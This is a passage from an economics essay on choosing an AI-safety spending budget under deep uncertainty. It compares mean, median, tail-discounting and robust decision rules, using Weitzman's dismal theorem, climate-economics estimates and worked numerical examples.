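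Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. At the central values of his model, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $10 trillion, 25 times as much as their package. Their figure comes from a judgement about many specific projects and his from an assumed curve, and neither rests on measured results. This disagreement explains, more than any choice between averages, why their package easily passes a cost-benefit test while optimal spending in the corrected Jones model is zero at a baseline risk of 0 to 2%.

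### Average the outcomes, not the inputs

Acting on the mean requires averaging a model's results over the possible values of its inputs, which can give a very different answer from running the model once with average inputs. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed how large the difference can be in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Suppose a policy will bring $1 million in 100 years, and the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The benefit is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $1,150 at 7%. The average of these values is about $185,000, the same as at a constant rate of 1.7%. Averaging the rates first gives 4%, and at that rate the benefit is worth less than $20,000.

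The gap arises because the high rate makes the distant benefit almost worthless, so nearly all of the average comes from the low-rate case. The equivalent rate falls from 3.5% for a benefit ten years away to 1.35% for one 200 years away, and continues towards 1% for more distant benefits.

It also matters which outcome one averages. The economist Christian Gollier noticed that compounding forwards gives the opposite result. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%, and the average of these amounts implies a rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by weighting each case by how much an extra dollar would be worth to people in it. The long-run rate then falls towards the lowest possible one, as Weitzman had said. Averages of money at different dates can conflict, so the rule is to average welfare.

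Averaging the optimal policies for each possible world breaks this rule. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, warns that the method can give very biased answers. de Bruin and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Optimal climate policy with fat-tailed uncertainty*, call it incoherent. They instead find the optimal policy under uncertainty across a set of, say, 1,000 possible worlds. In their climate model, this policy cuts emissions more than the optimal policy without uncertainty, while the average of the separate policies cuts them less.

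In the published Jones model of AI risk, averaging welfare gives a higher budget than averaging the budgets themselves, but in the corrected version it gives a lower one. An argument for the mean therefore does not justify Jones's "slightly more than 8%", which is an average of budgets.

### When the tail rules the mean

The main objection to the mean is that a few extreme cases can determine it. Multiplying many uncertain factors together often produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times the median, so the ratio between them rises quickly as σ increases.

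| σ | Mean divided by median | Share of outcomes below the mean | Share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% |

With σ at 2, 95% of outcomes lie between 1/50 and 50 times the median, which is a plausible range for something as poorly known as the effect of safety spending. Raising σ to 2.5 triples the mean but doesn't change the median. Twenty observations would often be too few to distinguish these two values of σ, and there are none for AI catastrophes. A critic can fairly say that the mean depends mostly on the analyst's guess about cases nobody has seen.

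Supporters of the mean reply that extreme cases are real and that ignoring them has led to bad forecasts. In *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly (2021) describe a bell curve fitted to the damage from US hurricanes. It predicts that only 1% of storms will cause more than $31.1 billion in damage, but three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did. When tails are this fat, the next record may be far worse than the worst event so far.

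In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus suggests a test for whether a problem with extreme risks has a best policy. His example is a rule about how far from a fault line people may build. An analyst works out the recommended distance for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and so on. If the distance converges, the tail may matter a lot, but the analysis still gives an answer. If the distance grows without limit, there is no best policy. The mean of a lognormal quantity passes this test, though it converges slowly when σ is large.

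### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change may fail it. He called the result the dismal theorem. His model compares today with a time about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting the damage from climate change, and Y = ln C is its growth. As Conte and Kelly summarise them, the theorem has four assumptions:

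- People are averse to risk.
- Growth equals an average plus a random shock multiplied by a scale, s.
- Nobody knows s, and prior beliefs about it follow a power law, so that very large values are unlikely but never ruled out.
- There are only finitely many observations from which to learn s.

Weitzman then works out how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future. In the standard utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If β is the discount for time, the answer is

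E[M] = β E[e^(−ηY)]

If growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known scale s, this equals β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), a finite number that economists use routinely.

The problem arises when people have to estimate s. Each possible value of s gives a different bell curve, some of them very wide, and averaging over them produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fatter tail. The probability of very negative growth now shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. If the probability density falls with the tenth power and η is 2, going from Y = −10 to Y = −20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but makes an extra unit of consumption about 485 million times more valuable. The product of the two keeps rising as Y falls, so the sum over all outcomes is infinite. More data raises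 the power, but the sum remains infinite because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. When η is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite for the same reason.

Taken literally, this would mean that society should give up nearly all its income for even a small reduction in warming. Weitzman did not recommend that. He put a floor under consumption, at the level where people die, and tied it to λ, the amount of consumption society would trade for its own survival. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. That is about 1% if λ is 100, which is close to an ordinary value of a statistical life, and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000. Any such floor makes the mean finite, and the exact theorem is that the mean grows without limit as λ does. Weitzman's example is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, which people would pay 83% of their consumption to avoid if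 λ is 1,000.

### The replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepts that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explains why in a 2010 draft. The utility function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so a society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

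A fat tail alone is also not enough to make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Suppose that consumption, instead of its logarithm, follows a power law near zero with exponent k. The expected value is then finite as long as risk aversion, η, is less than k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst, with a wide margin of error. If k is 3, the theorem holds only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. These estimates are reasonable evidence about wars and depressions, but every country in the data still had a functioning world around it, so the data can't show how likely a global collapse is.

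Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that the theorem does not model policies. A government needs to know how much its spending changes the expected loss, not just how large the loss is. If the worst asteroids are unstoppable, they add to the expected loss but have no bearing on the budget for asteroid defence. The mitigable share in the AI model likewise excludes the part of the risk that spending cannot reduce. This reply works only if spending cannot affect the worst cases. If it makes an infinitely bad outcome even slightly less likely, its expected benefit is also infinite.

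Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that an extra unit of consumption may be worth a great deal to people close to death but cannot be worth an infinite amount. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of future warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, each of which gives about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. In his simple model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level. The table applies his formulas with η at 2. It shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption if that value stops rising once consumption falls to a given level. Without warming, the value is 1.

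| Consumption level at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of today's (6°C) | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 9% (10°C) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 6% (15°C) | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

The top rows support Pindyck. With a cap at 10°C, the two tails give almost the same answer. With a lower cap, the thin tail is more worrying because it gives more weight to moderately severe warming. So knowing only that a tail is fat does little to settle how much to spend.

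The lower rows of the table support Weitzman. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1%, the floors he gives for λ of 100 and 1,000, raises the fat-tailed figure almost fivefold and leaves the thin-tailed one unchanged. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, makes essentially this point to his critics. He agrees that capping utility or cutting off the distribution removes the infinity, but says the result is still a very large number that depends on exactly how this is done. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analysis, but to try many different assumptions about the extremes and trust only conclusions that hold under all of them.

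Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He found that the objections about policy and about the shape of the tail apply only to Weitzman's original model, and that extending the model avoids them. He considers the objection to the utility function valid, but it leaves open how bad a catastrophe is for a society, especially when the catastrophe changes the size of the population.

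Larger climate models suggest that the tail affects the results but doesn't dominate them. De Bruin and Krishnamurthy use a utility function that limits how bad low consumption can be, and still find that uncertainty leads to earlier and deeper emission cuts. Traeger finds that uncertainty adds about 50% to the carbon price under standard assumptions. He also disputes Weitzman's suggestion that fat tails make the debate about discounting secondary. When he halves the rate at which people discount future welfare, from 1.4% to 0.7% a year, the carbon price rises from almost $150 to over $600 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule can determine when cost-benefit analysis applies.

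### Whether the theorem applies to AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among the disasters that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change, and Nordhaus gave "robotic enslavement" as an exotic example of a tail event. Weitzman thought climate change was the more serious threat, but he worked through comparisons only with genetically modified crops and asteroids. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. Nobody has a similar record for AI, so by his standard it belongs nearer to climate change than to asteroids.

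Even so, the theorem does not carry over if only living people count. It needs losses that grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the Jones model, AI either kills people or leaves them with their normal consumption, and death costs each person the rest of one life. At $10 million each, the largest possible loss for 340 million Americans is $3.4 quadrillion, which is enormous but finite. The probability of catastrophe can't have an unlimited tail either, since it stops at 100%. However wide the disagreement about the baseline risk, the mean loss is an average probability multiplied by a finite cost. (How to combine the forecasts of experts who disagree is a separate problem.)

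In Weitzman's formula with η at 2, people would give up a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + λq) of their consumption to remove a risk of size q. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so if people pay over ten years, λ is 18. They would pay about 8% of their consumption for a decade to remove a 0.5% risk, compared with 83% in Weitzman's example. For a 10% risk they would pay 64%. These are maximums for removing the whole risk, and a real programme would remove only part of it. Fates worse than death would raise the amounts, but the amounts would stay finite as long as one person's suffering has a limit.

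The problem returns once the analysis includes future people without limit. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the future will contain as many lives as exist now, a one-quarter chance of twice as many, a one-eighth chance of four times as many, and so on. Each of the infinitely many cases adds half the present population to the expected total, so the total is infinite. Stopping after 30 cases, when the odds are about one in a billion, gives an expected future of 15 present populations. If the number of lives quadruples at each step, stopping at the same odds gives 537 million present populations. This is Weitzman's problem in a new form, because an analyst could not learn from any evidence which pattern is right.

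Discounting does not reliably solve the problem. Weitzman showed that when the discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate for the distant future approaches the lowest possible rate. If there is any chance that the right rate for future welfare is zero, the average weight on future lives never falls below that probability, however far away they are.

With the corrected AI model's central values, including a 1% baseline risk, the best budget is zero when survival is worth $10 million per living person. It rises to 15.8% of income at ten times that value, about 60% at a thousand times and about 96% at a million times. Shulman and Thornley make the same criticism of arguments that treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, which they say justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. The two would have governments count what present citizens are willing to pay, including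 for the sake of their descendants. That keeps the mean finite, but it is mainly a claim about what democracies can accept. Someone who believes that future lives matter equally could agree with it as politics and still think the resulting budget far too small.

A more principled limit follows from the axioms themselves. An infinitely bad outcome violates continuity, because no gamble that includes it could be as good as a mediocre result. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's full set of axioms implies bounded utility, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Someone who defends the mean by appealing to these axioms therefore can't also give the future infinite value. But the axioms don't determine where the limit lies, and a limit of a million times the value of present lives is as consistent with them as a limit of twice that value.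 Ignoring very small probabilities instead gives up part of expected-utility theory and belongs with the case for the median.

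## The case for acting on the median or central estimate

In the higher-risk version of the corrected Jones model, a government that acts on the median adds almost nothing to its current spending. A related practice is to act on a best guess by adopting the budget from a central run.

### Outliers, advocates and votes

The main attraction of the median is that it doesn't depend on how far out the extremes are. Suppose analysts think the baseline risk is between 0 and 2%, then decide there is a one-in-ten chance that it is between 2% and 10%. If they spread the probability evenly within each range, the mean risk rises from 1% to 1.5%, but the median rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

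The median budget can still depend on the upper limit assumed for the risk. When Jones raised that limit from 2% to 10%, he stretched the whole range, which made every percentile of the risk five times as high. The median budget in the published model then nearly tripled, a larger proportional increase than the mean's.

A median is also harder for interested parties to manipulate. If five advisers each name a budget and the government takes the middle one, an adviser who wants more than the middle figure gains nothing by asking for ten times as much. If the government averages the five, that adviser can raise the budget by exaggerating. Interested parties can still move a median by adding entries to the list, for example by commissioning many scenarios that all lean the same way.

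In the Jones model, welfare in each run falls steadily as spending moves away from that run's best budget in either direction, so the median of these best budgets gives higher welfare than any other budget in at least half of the runs. Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most runs also relies on a majority, since it holds in 65% of them. With the units corrected, any extra spending is justified in only about 15% of the same runs. All ten million runs use one set of equations and one economist's ranges for the inputs, so a majority of them is a poor guide to the balance of evidence.

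### Mean and median in climate economics

Climate economics offers a better test, because many research teams have estimated the same quantity, the social cost of carbon. This is the total future damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. They then drew ten million values, each time picking a study at random, then an estimate from that study, then a value from the estimate's range of uncertainty. The median was $39 a tonne, and the mean was $132 even after they removed the top and bottom 0.1% of values.

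Tol (2025), in *Conceptual winsorizing*, uses a larger collection of 14,152 estimates from 446 papers, which run from −$2,000 to $200 million per tonne of carbon. He tries several ways of limiting the outliers. One caps each estimate at the most a country could pay, the price at which its emissions would cost its entire income. Another caps it at the carbon tax that would raise as much as all the country's existing taxes. The table converts his results to dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide by dividing them by 3.67.

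| Estimates | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, as published | $39 | $132 |
| Moore and colleagues, reweighted to match expert opinion | $185 | $283 |
| Tol, no limit | $35 | $664 |
| Tol, capped at ability to pay | $35 | $102 |
| Tol, capped at existing tax revenue | $35 | $60 |

The medians of the two published collections are only a few dollars apart, and neither cap changes Tol's median. His uncapped mean is nearly useless because its standard error is more than three times the mean. Tol, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern, still thinks policy should consider the mean, and he uses the caps to keep a few outliers from dominating it.

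The gap between mean and median comes from a minority of studies that find much greater damage. Moore and colleagues found that estimates in the top tenth were far more likely than others to assume that warming does lasting harm to economic growth (odds ratio 8.2) and more likely to include climate tipping points (2.1). High estimates are also more sensitive to the discount rate. In *Meta-emulation* (2025), a one-percentage-point rise in the annual rate at which people discount future welfare lowers the median by $66 per tonne of carbon and the 95th percentile by $329.

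These high estimates are not simply mistakes. Moore and colleagues surveyed the 176 authors whose papers they had collected and received 68 replies. More than four-fifths put the true social cost of carbon above their own estimate of the published average. Most also thought that including climate tipping points improves a model, yet only about 2% of the published distribution comes from models that include them. When the team reweighted the literature to match experts' views on model structure and discounting, the mean roughly doubled, but the median rose almost fivefold.

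So a median protects well against a few extreme estimates but very little against many similar ones. Most of the papers change one or two features of an older, simpler model, so the typical paper leaves out most of what the experts would include. Distributions with similar medians can also give different probabilities for the worst cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 distribution has a median of $157, not far below the reweighted distribution's $185, but it gives a 17% chance that the cost exceeds $350, compared with 27% in the reweighted distribution.

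The result depends on who votes even when the voters are people. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) calculates the carbon tax implied by attitudes to time and risk in 76 countries. The median country would choose about $10 per tonne of carbon, the median person $4 and the median scholar $24.

### Best-guess models

Climate economists long relied on optimising a single best-guess model. The best known is Nordhaus's DICE, which combines a simple climate model with a model of world economic growth. The modeller sets the parameters to their central estimates, then finds the path of emission cuts that gives the highest welfare and the carbon price that path implies. Changing one parameter at a time shows which matter most. The method takes little computation, and critics can see exactly which assumption they disagree with.

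One version of DICE put the social cost of carbon at $43 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020, close to the published median of $39, probably because so many studies start from DICE or a similar model. But a single central run can differ from the mean or median. In *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, the average of the countries' preferred taxes is $15.40 per tonne of carbon, while a single run with average preferences gives only $9.30. In the published AI model, by contrast, the central run is more than twice the median.

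### What a median leaves out

A median depends on how likely the scenarios on each side are, but not on how much is at stake in them. In the corrected AI model, the first dollar of safety spending returns about 42 cents if the baseline risk is 1% and about $2.10 if it is 5%. If a government gives the 5% figure a 40% chance of being right and the 1% figure a 60% chance, the first dollar returns $1.09 on average, so some spending is worthwhile, but the median budget is zero. The mean and median conflict in this way whenever the chance of the higher figure is between about 35% and 50%. If the higher figure is a 10% risk, the conflict starts at a chance of about 15%.

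The median is the right choice if the loss from missing the best budget is proportional to the size of the miss and equal in both directions. That condition fails here because withholding a dollar when the risk is 5% forgoes a net gain of $1.10, while spending one when the risk is 1% loses 58 cents.

Ranking budgets by their median outcome is worse still. If the chance of catastrophe is 49%, the median outcome is survival whatever the government does, so the best budget is zero. At 51%, the median outcome without spending is extinction, and the best budget is just enough to bring the risk down to a half, because further reductions have no value under this rule. With the central values for the mitigable share and effectiveness, that takes about 0.6% of GDP a year for a decade.

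Majority comparisons can also form a cycle when the choice is between whole programmes and not just the size of one budget. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives a general construction, and its three-scenario version is easy to check. The numbers are the value of each programme in three equally likely scenarios.

| Programme | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
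| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three scenarios favour moving from A to B, two favour moving from B to C, and two favour moving from C to D. But D is worse than A in all three.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Some philosophers propose ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes, which is a more selective way to keep extreme cases from deciding everything. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) illustrates the problem with a story in which a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying. But if the value of happy days has no upper limit, the stranger can always promise enough of them to outweigh the doubt. A government that maximises expected welfare without such a limit could be exploited in the same way. Anyone who described a terrible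 enough scenario could claim its whole budget, much as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the early eighteenth century, and others then suggested thresholds. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, a risk that reasonable people disregard. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37. Among contemporary philosophers, Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small enough probabilities but don't have to, while Bradley Monton argues that they should. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the odds of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. He thinks the threshold is a personal matter within reason, but would call a threshold of one half irrational.

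*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a way of ignoring small probabilities called tail discounting. It orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes only very unlikely extremes, but as the threshold approaches one half, only the median outcome remains. Ranking options by their median outcome is therefore tail discounting with a threshold of about one half, which Monton rejects.

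### Objections to ignoring small probabilities

The simplest rule ignores each unlikely outcome separately, so its advice depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century averages about 1 in 9 million per hour. Someone who treated a catastrophe in each hour as a separate outcome could use Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold to ignore the entire risk.

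The simple rule also violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. Under Buffon's threshold, a free programme that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving a city would count as no better than doing nothing. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties handles this case, but Kosonen shows that more complicated violations remain. Ignoring unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes leads either to other dominance violations or to circular preferences.

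Tail discounting avoids these problems but, like ranking by medians, violates the independence axiom. In an example from Kosonen, a person chooses between nothing for certain and an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million, and sensibly takes nothing. If the choice matters only 2% of the time, and the person gets $1 either way in the other 98%, the gamble becomes a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. With a threshold of 1%, tail discounting now ranks the gamble higher, however large the loss.

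Such a person would even pay to give up the chance to back out of the gamble later. Kosonen concludes that these problems undermine the view as a theory of rational choice.

With any threshold, a small change in probability can also sharply change an option's value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under tail discounting, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. For the median, the threshold is 50%, and ordinary policy disputes often involve probabilities near that.

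Defenders of discounting can reply that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then for one for 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

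On any theory, either some trade of this kind is not worth making, or all of them are, or "better than" is not transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the first kind of theory timid and the second reckless, and they do not endorse any of the three options. Timid theories can make the value of helping people here depend on how many good lives exist in distant galaxies. Reckless theories imply that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward for certain, and they also conflict with plausible dominance principles.

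The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless view. Kosonen reports that Wilkinson showed that a theory that rejects it must either let unaffected parts of the world influence the choice or violate stochastic dominance. (Stochastic dominance says that one option is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level.) Kosonen thinks that some intuitively compelling principle must be given up, and that avoiding the stranger's trick requires some discounting despite its costs.

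### Whether AI risk is a tiny probability

A catastrophe caused by a particle collider really would be a tiny-probability event. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven, one group of physicists put an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. Kent (2003) objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this limit still allowed for 120 expected deaths. He also discusses a report that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, would have accepted a risk of up to three in a million that the first test would end life on Earth. Both risks fall below the thresholds Buffon and Condorcet set for ignoring a risk, but look serious when measured by expected deaths.

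Estimates of AI risk are thousands of times larger. Jones's central value is 1%, and the survey of AI researchers that he cites has medians of 5% or 10% and means above 10%. Kosonen quotes 1 in 1,000 as a very conservative figure for an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and even that is ten times Buffon's threshold. Someone can therefore use any of these thresholds to ignore the risk only if their estimate is far below 1%.

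The chance that a particular sum of money prevents the catastrophe can be much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, but Condorcet would not. If a government divides the money into a thousand equal grants, each one lowers the risk by about 1 in 65 million, which both would ignore. Applying Condorcet's threshold to the reduction in risk can therefore justify the whole budget but none of the individual grants.

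Tarsney argues that a small change in probability is different from a small probability. If spending lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.99%, catastrophe and survival are both likely enough to count before and after. How the world turns out matters, not whether this particular spending made the difference. Tail discounting with a low threshold then leads to much the same decisions as maximizing expected value.

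A rule can ignore small shifts as well, but Tarsney proves that, given very weak assumptions, any rule that always does so leads to circles like the one from A to D. He suggests that people who dislike both extremes should leave some options unranked.

The size of AI risk is therefore a poor reason to choose the median budget, and distrust of the inputs is a better one. But capping the extremes and then taking the mean, as Tol does for carbon, addresses this distrust more directly. It limits how much one unsupported scenario can change the budget, while still giving weight to a 40% chance that the risk is 5%.

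## The case for robust criteria

Capping the extreme scenarios and then taking the mean still requires a probability for every remaining scenario. A government that assigns a 40% probability to the baseline risk being 5% should be able to explain why that probability isn't 20%, and nobody can do this for AI. Supporters of robust criteria try to avoid assigning such probabilities, but they define an acceptable result in different ways, and their definitions can lead to very different budgets.

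### A worked example

Suppose AI could be harmless, moderately dangerous or severely dangerous, with a baseline risk of zero, 1% or 10% respectively. A government can spend nothing extra, or an extra 1% or 5% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows each budget's net gain compared with spending nothing extra, in years of consumption per person.

| Budget | Harmless | Moderate | Severe | Mean at odds of 60, 30 and 10% | Mean at odds of 55, 30 and 15% | Largest regret |
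|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.10 |
| 1% of GDP | −0.10 | +0.14 | +1.10 | 0.092 | 0.152 | 2.00 |
| 5% of GDP | −0.50 | −0.02 | +3.10 | 0.004 | 0.184 | 0.50 |

In this example, survival is worth 120 years of consumption, about as much as in the Jones model. In the severe state, the 1% budget lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 1.20 years of consumption. The budget costs 0.10 years, so the net gain is 1.10 years. The figures are invented, and they assume that spending reduces risk two to six times as effectively as it does at the central values of the Jones model.

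If the three states have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, the 1% budget has the highest mean. The harmless state is both the most likely and the median, so a government that plans for either spends nothing. Minimax regret means choosing the budget with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a government gains and the most it could have gained. If AI turns out to be severely dangerous, a government that spent 1% gains 1.10 instead of 3.10, a regret of 2.00. The largest regret from spending 5% is 0.50, which arises if AI is harmless and the money achieves nothing, so the minimax regret choice is 5%.

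Moving five percentage points of probability from the harmless state to the severe one gives the 5% budget the highest mean as well. The ranking changes when the probability of the severe state reaches 13.7%. No survey of experts could distinguish a 10% chance from a 15% chance for an event like this, which is a good reason to want a rule that doesn't depend on that probability.

### Maximin and the worst model

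The statistician Abraham Wald developed the oldest robust rule, maximin, in the 1940s. It tells a government to choose the budget x whose worst result is best:

maximise over x: min over s of W(x, s)

W(x, s) is total welfare in state s. We use total welfare because the net gains in the table leave out how bad each state is before any extra spending. Spending nothing would rank first by worst net gain, because it can never produce a net loss. A 10% risk of death reduces total welfare by the equivalent of 12 years of consumption. The loss in the severe state, including both the spending and the remaining risk, is 12 years with no extra spending, 10.9 with the 1% budget and 8.9 with the 5% budget. The loss in the other two states never exceeds 1.22 years. The severe state is therefore the worst at every budget, and the 5% budget is best under maximin because it makes the loss in that state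 smallest.

That result depends on which states are in the table, because maximin bases the whole decision on the worst state that anyone includes. If we add a hopeless state, in which the risk is 20% and no spending can reduce it, the loss in that state is 24 years without extra spending and up to 24.5 with it. The hopeless state is then the worst one at every budget, so the maximin choice is no extra spending, even if the odds of that state are one in a billion.

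The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection in 1975 with the example of a person choosing between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job requires a flight, and the plane could crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a milder version in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision maker starts with a set P of probability distributions that seem reasonable, works out the expected welfare of each option under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest figure:

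maximise over x: min over p in P of Σ p(s)W(x, s)

The maxmin rule explains why people avoid betting on Ellsberg's urn. Someone who follows it and thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70% values a bet on either red or black as if that color's share were 30%. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that weaken independence and add an explicit dislike of uncertainty.

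If P contains both sets of odds in the table, the worse set is always 55, 30 and 15%, and the rule leads to 5%. A hopeless state with odds of one in a billion would change nothing, because it would hardly affect any expected value. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent limited the worst case in another way. They had a central bank prepare for the worst model within a fixed statistical distance of its preferred one. In both versions an analyst has to decide how wide the set should be, and a wide enough set brings back Wald's rule. (Lashkari suggested a maximin version of the Jones model.)

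### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji removed the sharp edge of the set in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). A decision maker gives each model i a probability πᵢ, but dislikes being unsure which model is right:

maximise over x: Σ πᵢ φ(Wᵢ(x))

Here Wᵢ is expected welfare if model i is right, and φ is a curve that flattens as welfare rises, so that a loss in a bad model counts for more than an equal gain in a good one. A common choice is φ(W) = W^(1−a)/(1−a), where a measures ambiguity aversion. Maximising the expected value of φ has the same effect as multiplying each model's probability by W^(−a) and taking the mean. At a = 0 the criterion is ordinary expected welfare, and it approaches maximin as a grows without limit.

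In the worked example, welfare is 120 when there is no risk and no spending. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best budget switches from 1% to 5% when *a* reaches about 4.4. The government then acts as if the probabilities were 57%, 29% and 14%.

Van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017), in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, used the same function to ask how a government should respond to people who think climate science is wrong. They ran two versions of the climate-economy model DICE. In the "science" version, warming peaks at 7°C without a carbon price. In the "denier" version, emissions don't affect temperature, which peaks at 1.3°C. Pricing carbon brings a gain worth 17% of a year's world GDP if the scientists are right and a loss of 7% if the deniers are. Both maximin and minimax regret favour a carbon price, and so does the mean unless the deniers have more than about a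 70% chance of being right.

The choice of rule matters less than those percentages suggest. When the government can set any price, the mean gives $21.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide if the deniers are certainly wrong, $19.10 if they have a 10% chance of being right and $10.80 if they have a 50% chance. With an ambiguity aversion of 800, a government that gives the deniers a 50% chance would act as if the chance were 20%. But *Climate Economics for the Age of President Trump*, Rezai and van der Ploeg's slides from a 2017 talk, gives 60 as a typical value. At that level, a government that gives the deniers a 61% chance would lower peak warming only from 4.5°C to 4.3°C. A lower discount rate for policymakers has a far greater effect, raising the price from $21.10 to $91.30.

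Ambiguity aversion has so little effect there because total welfare in the two versions differs by only about 0.2%, as the published adjustments to the odds imply. In the AI example, welfare in the harmless and severe states differs by nearly 10%. A coefficient of 60 would multiply the odds of the severe state relative to the harmless one by about 150, which is close to maximin. The coefficient means little apart from the welfare scale it was estimated on, so someone who takes it from climate economics or finance and puts it into an AI model could get an extreme answer without intending to.

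### Minimax regret and the list of options

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because he thought Wald's rule too pessimistic. In symbols, a government should

minimise over x: max over s of [max over y of W(y, s) − W(x, s)]

The term in brackets is the regret of choosing x in state s, where y is any available option. In the hopeless state, where the risk is 20% whatever the government spends, the regret is zero with no extra spending, 0.10 for the 1% budget and 0.50 for the 5% budget. Including this state doesn't change the largest regrets in the table, so the choice is still 5%.

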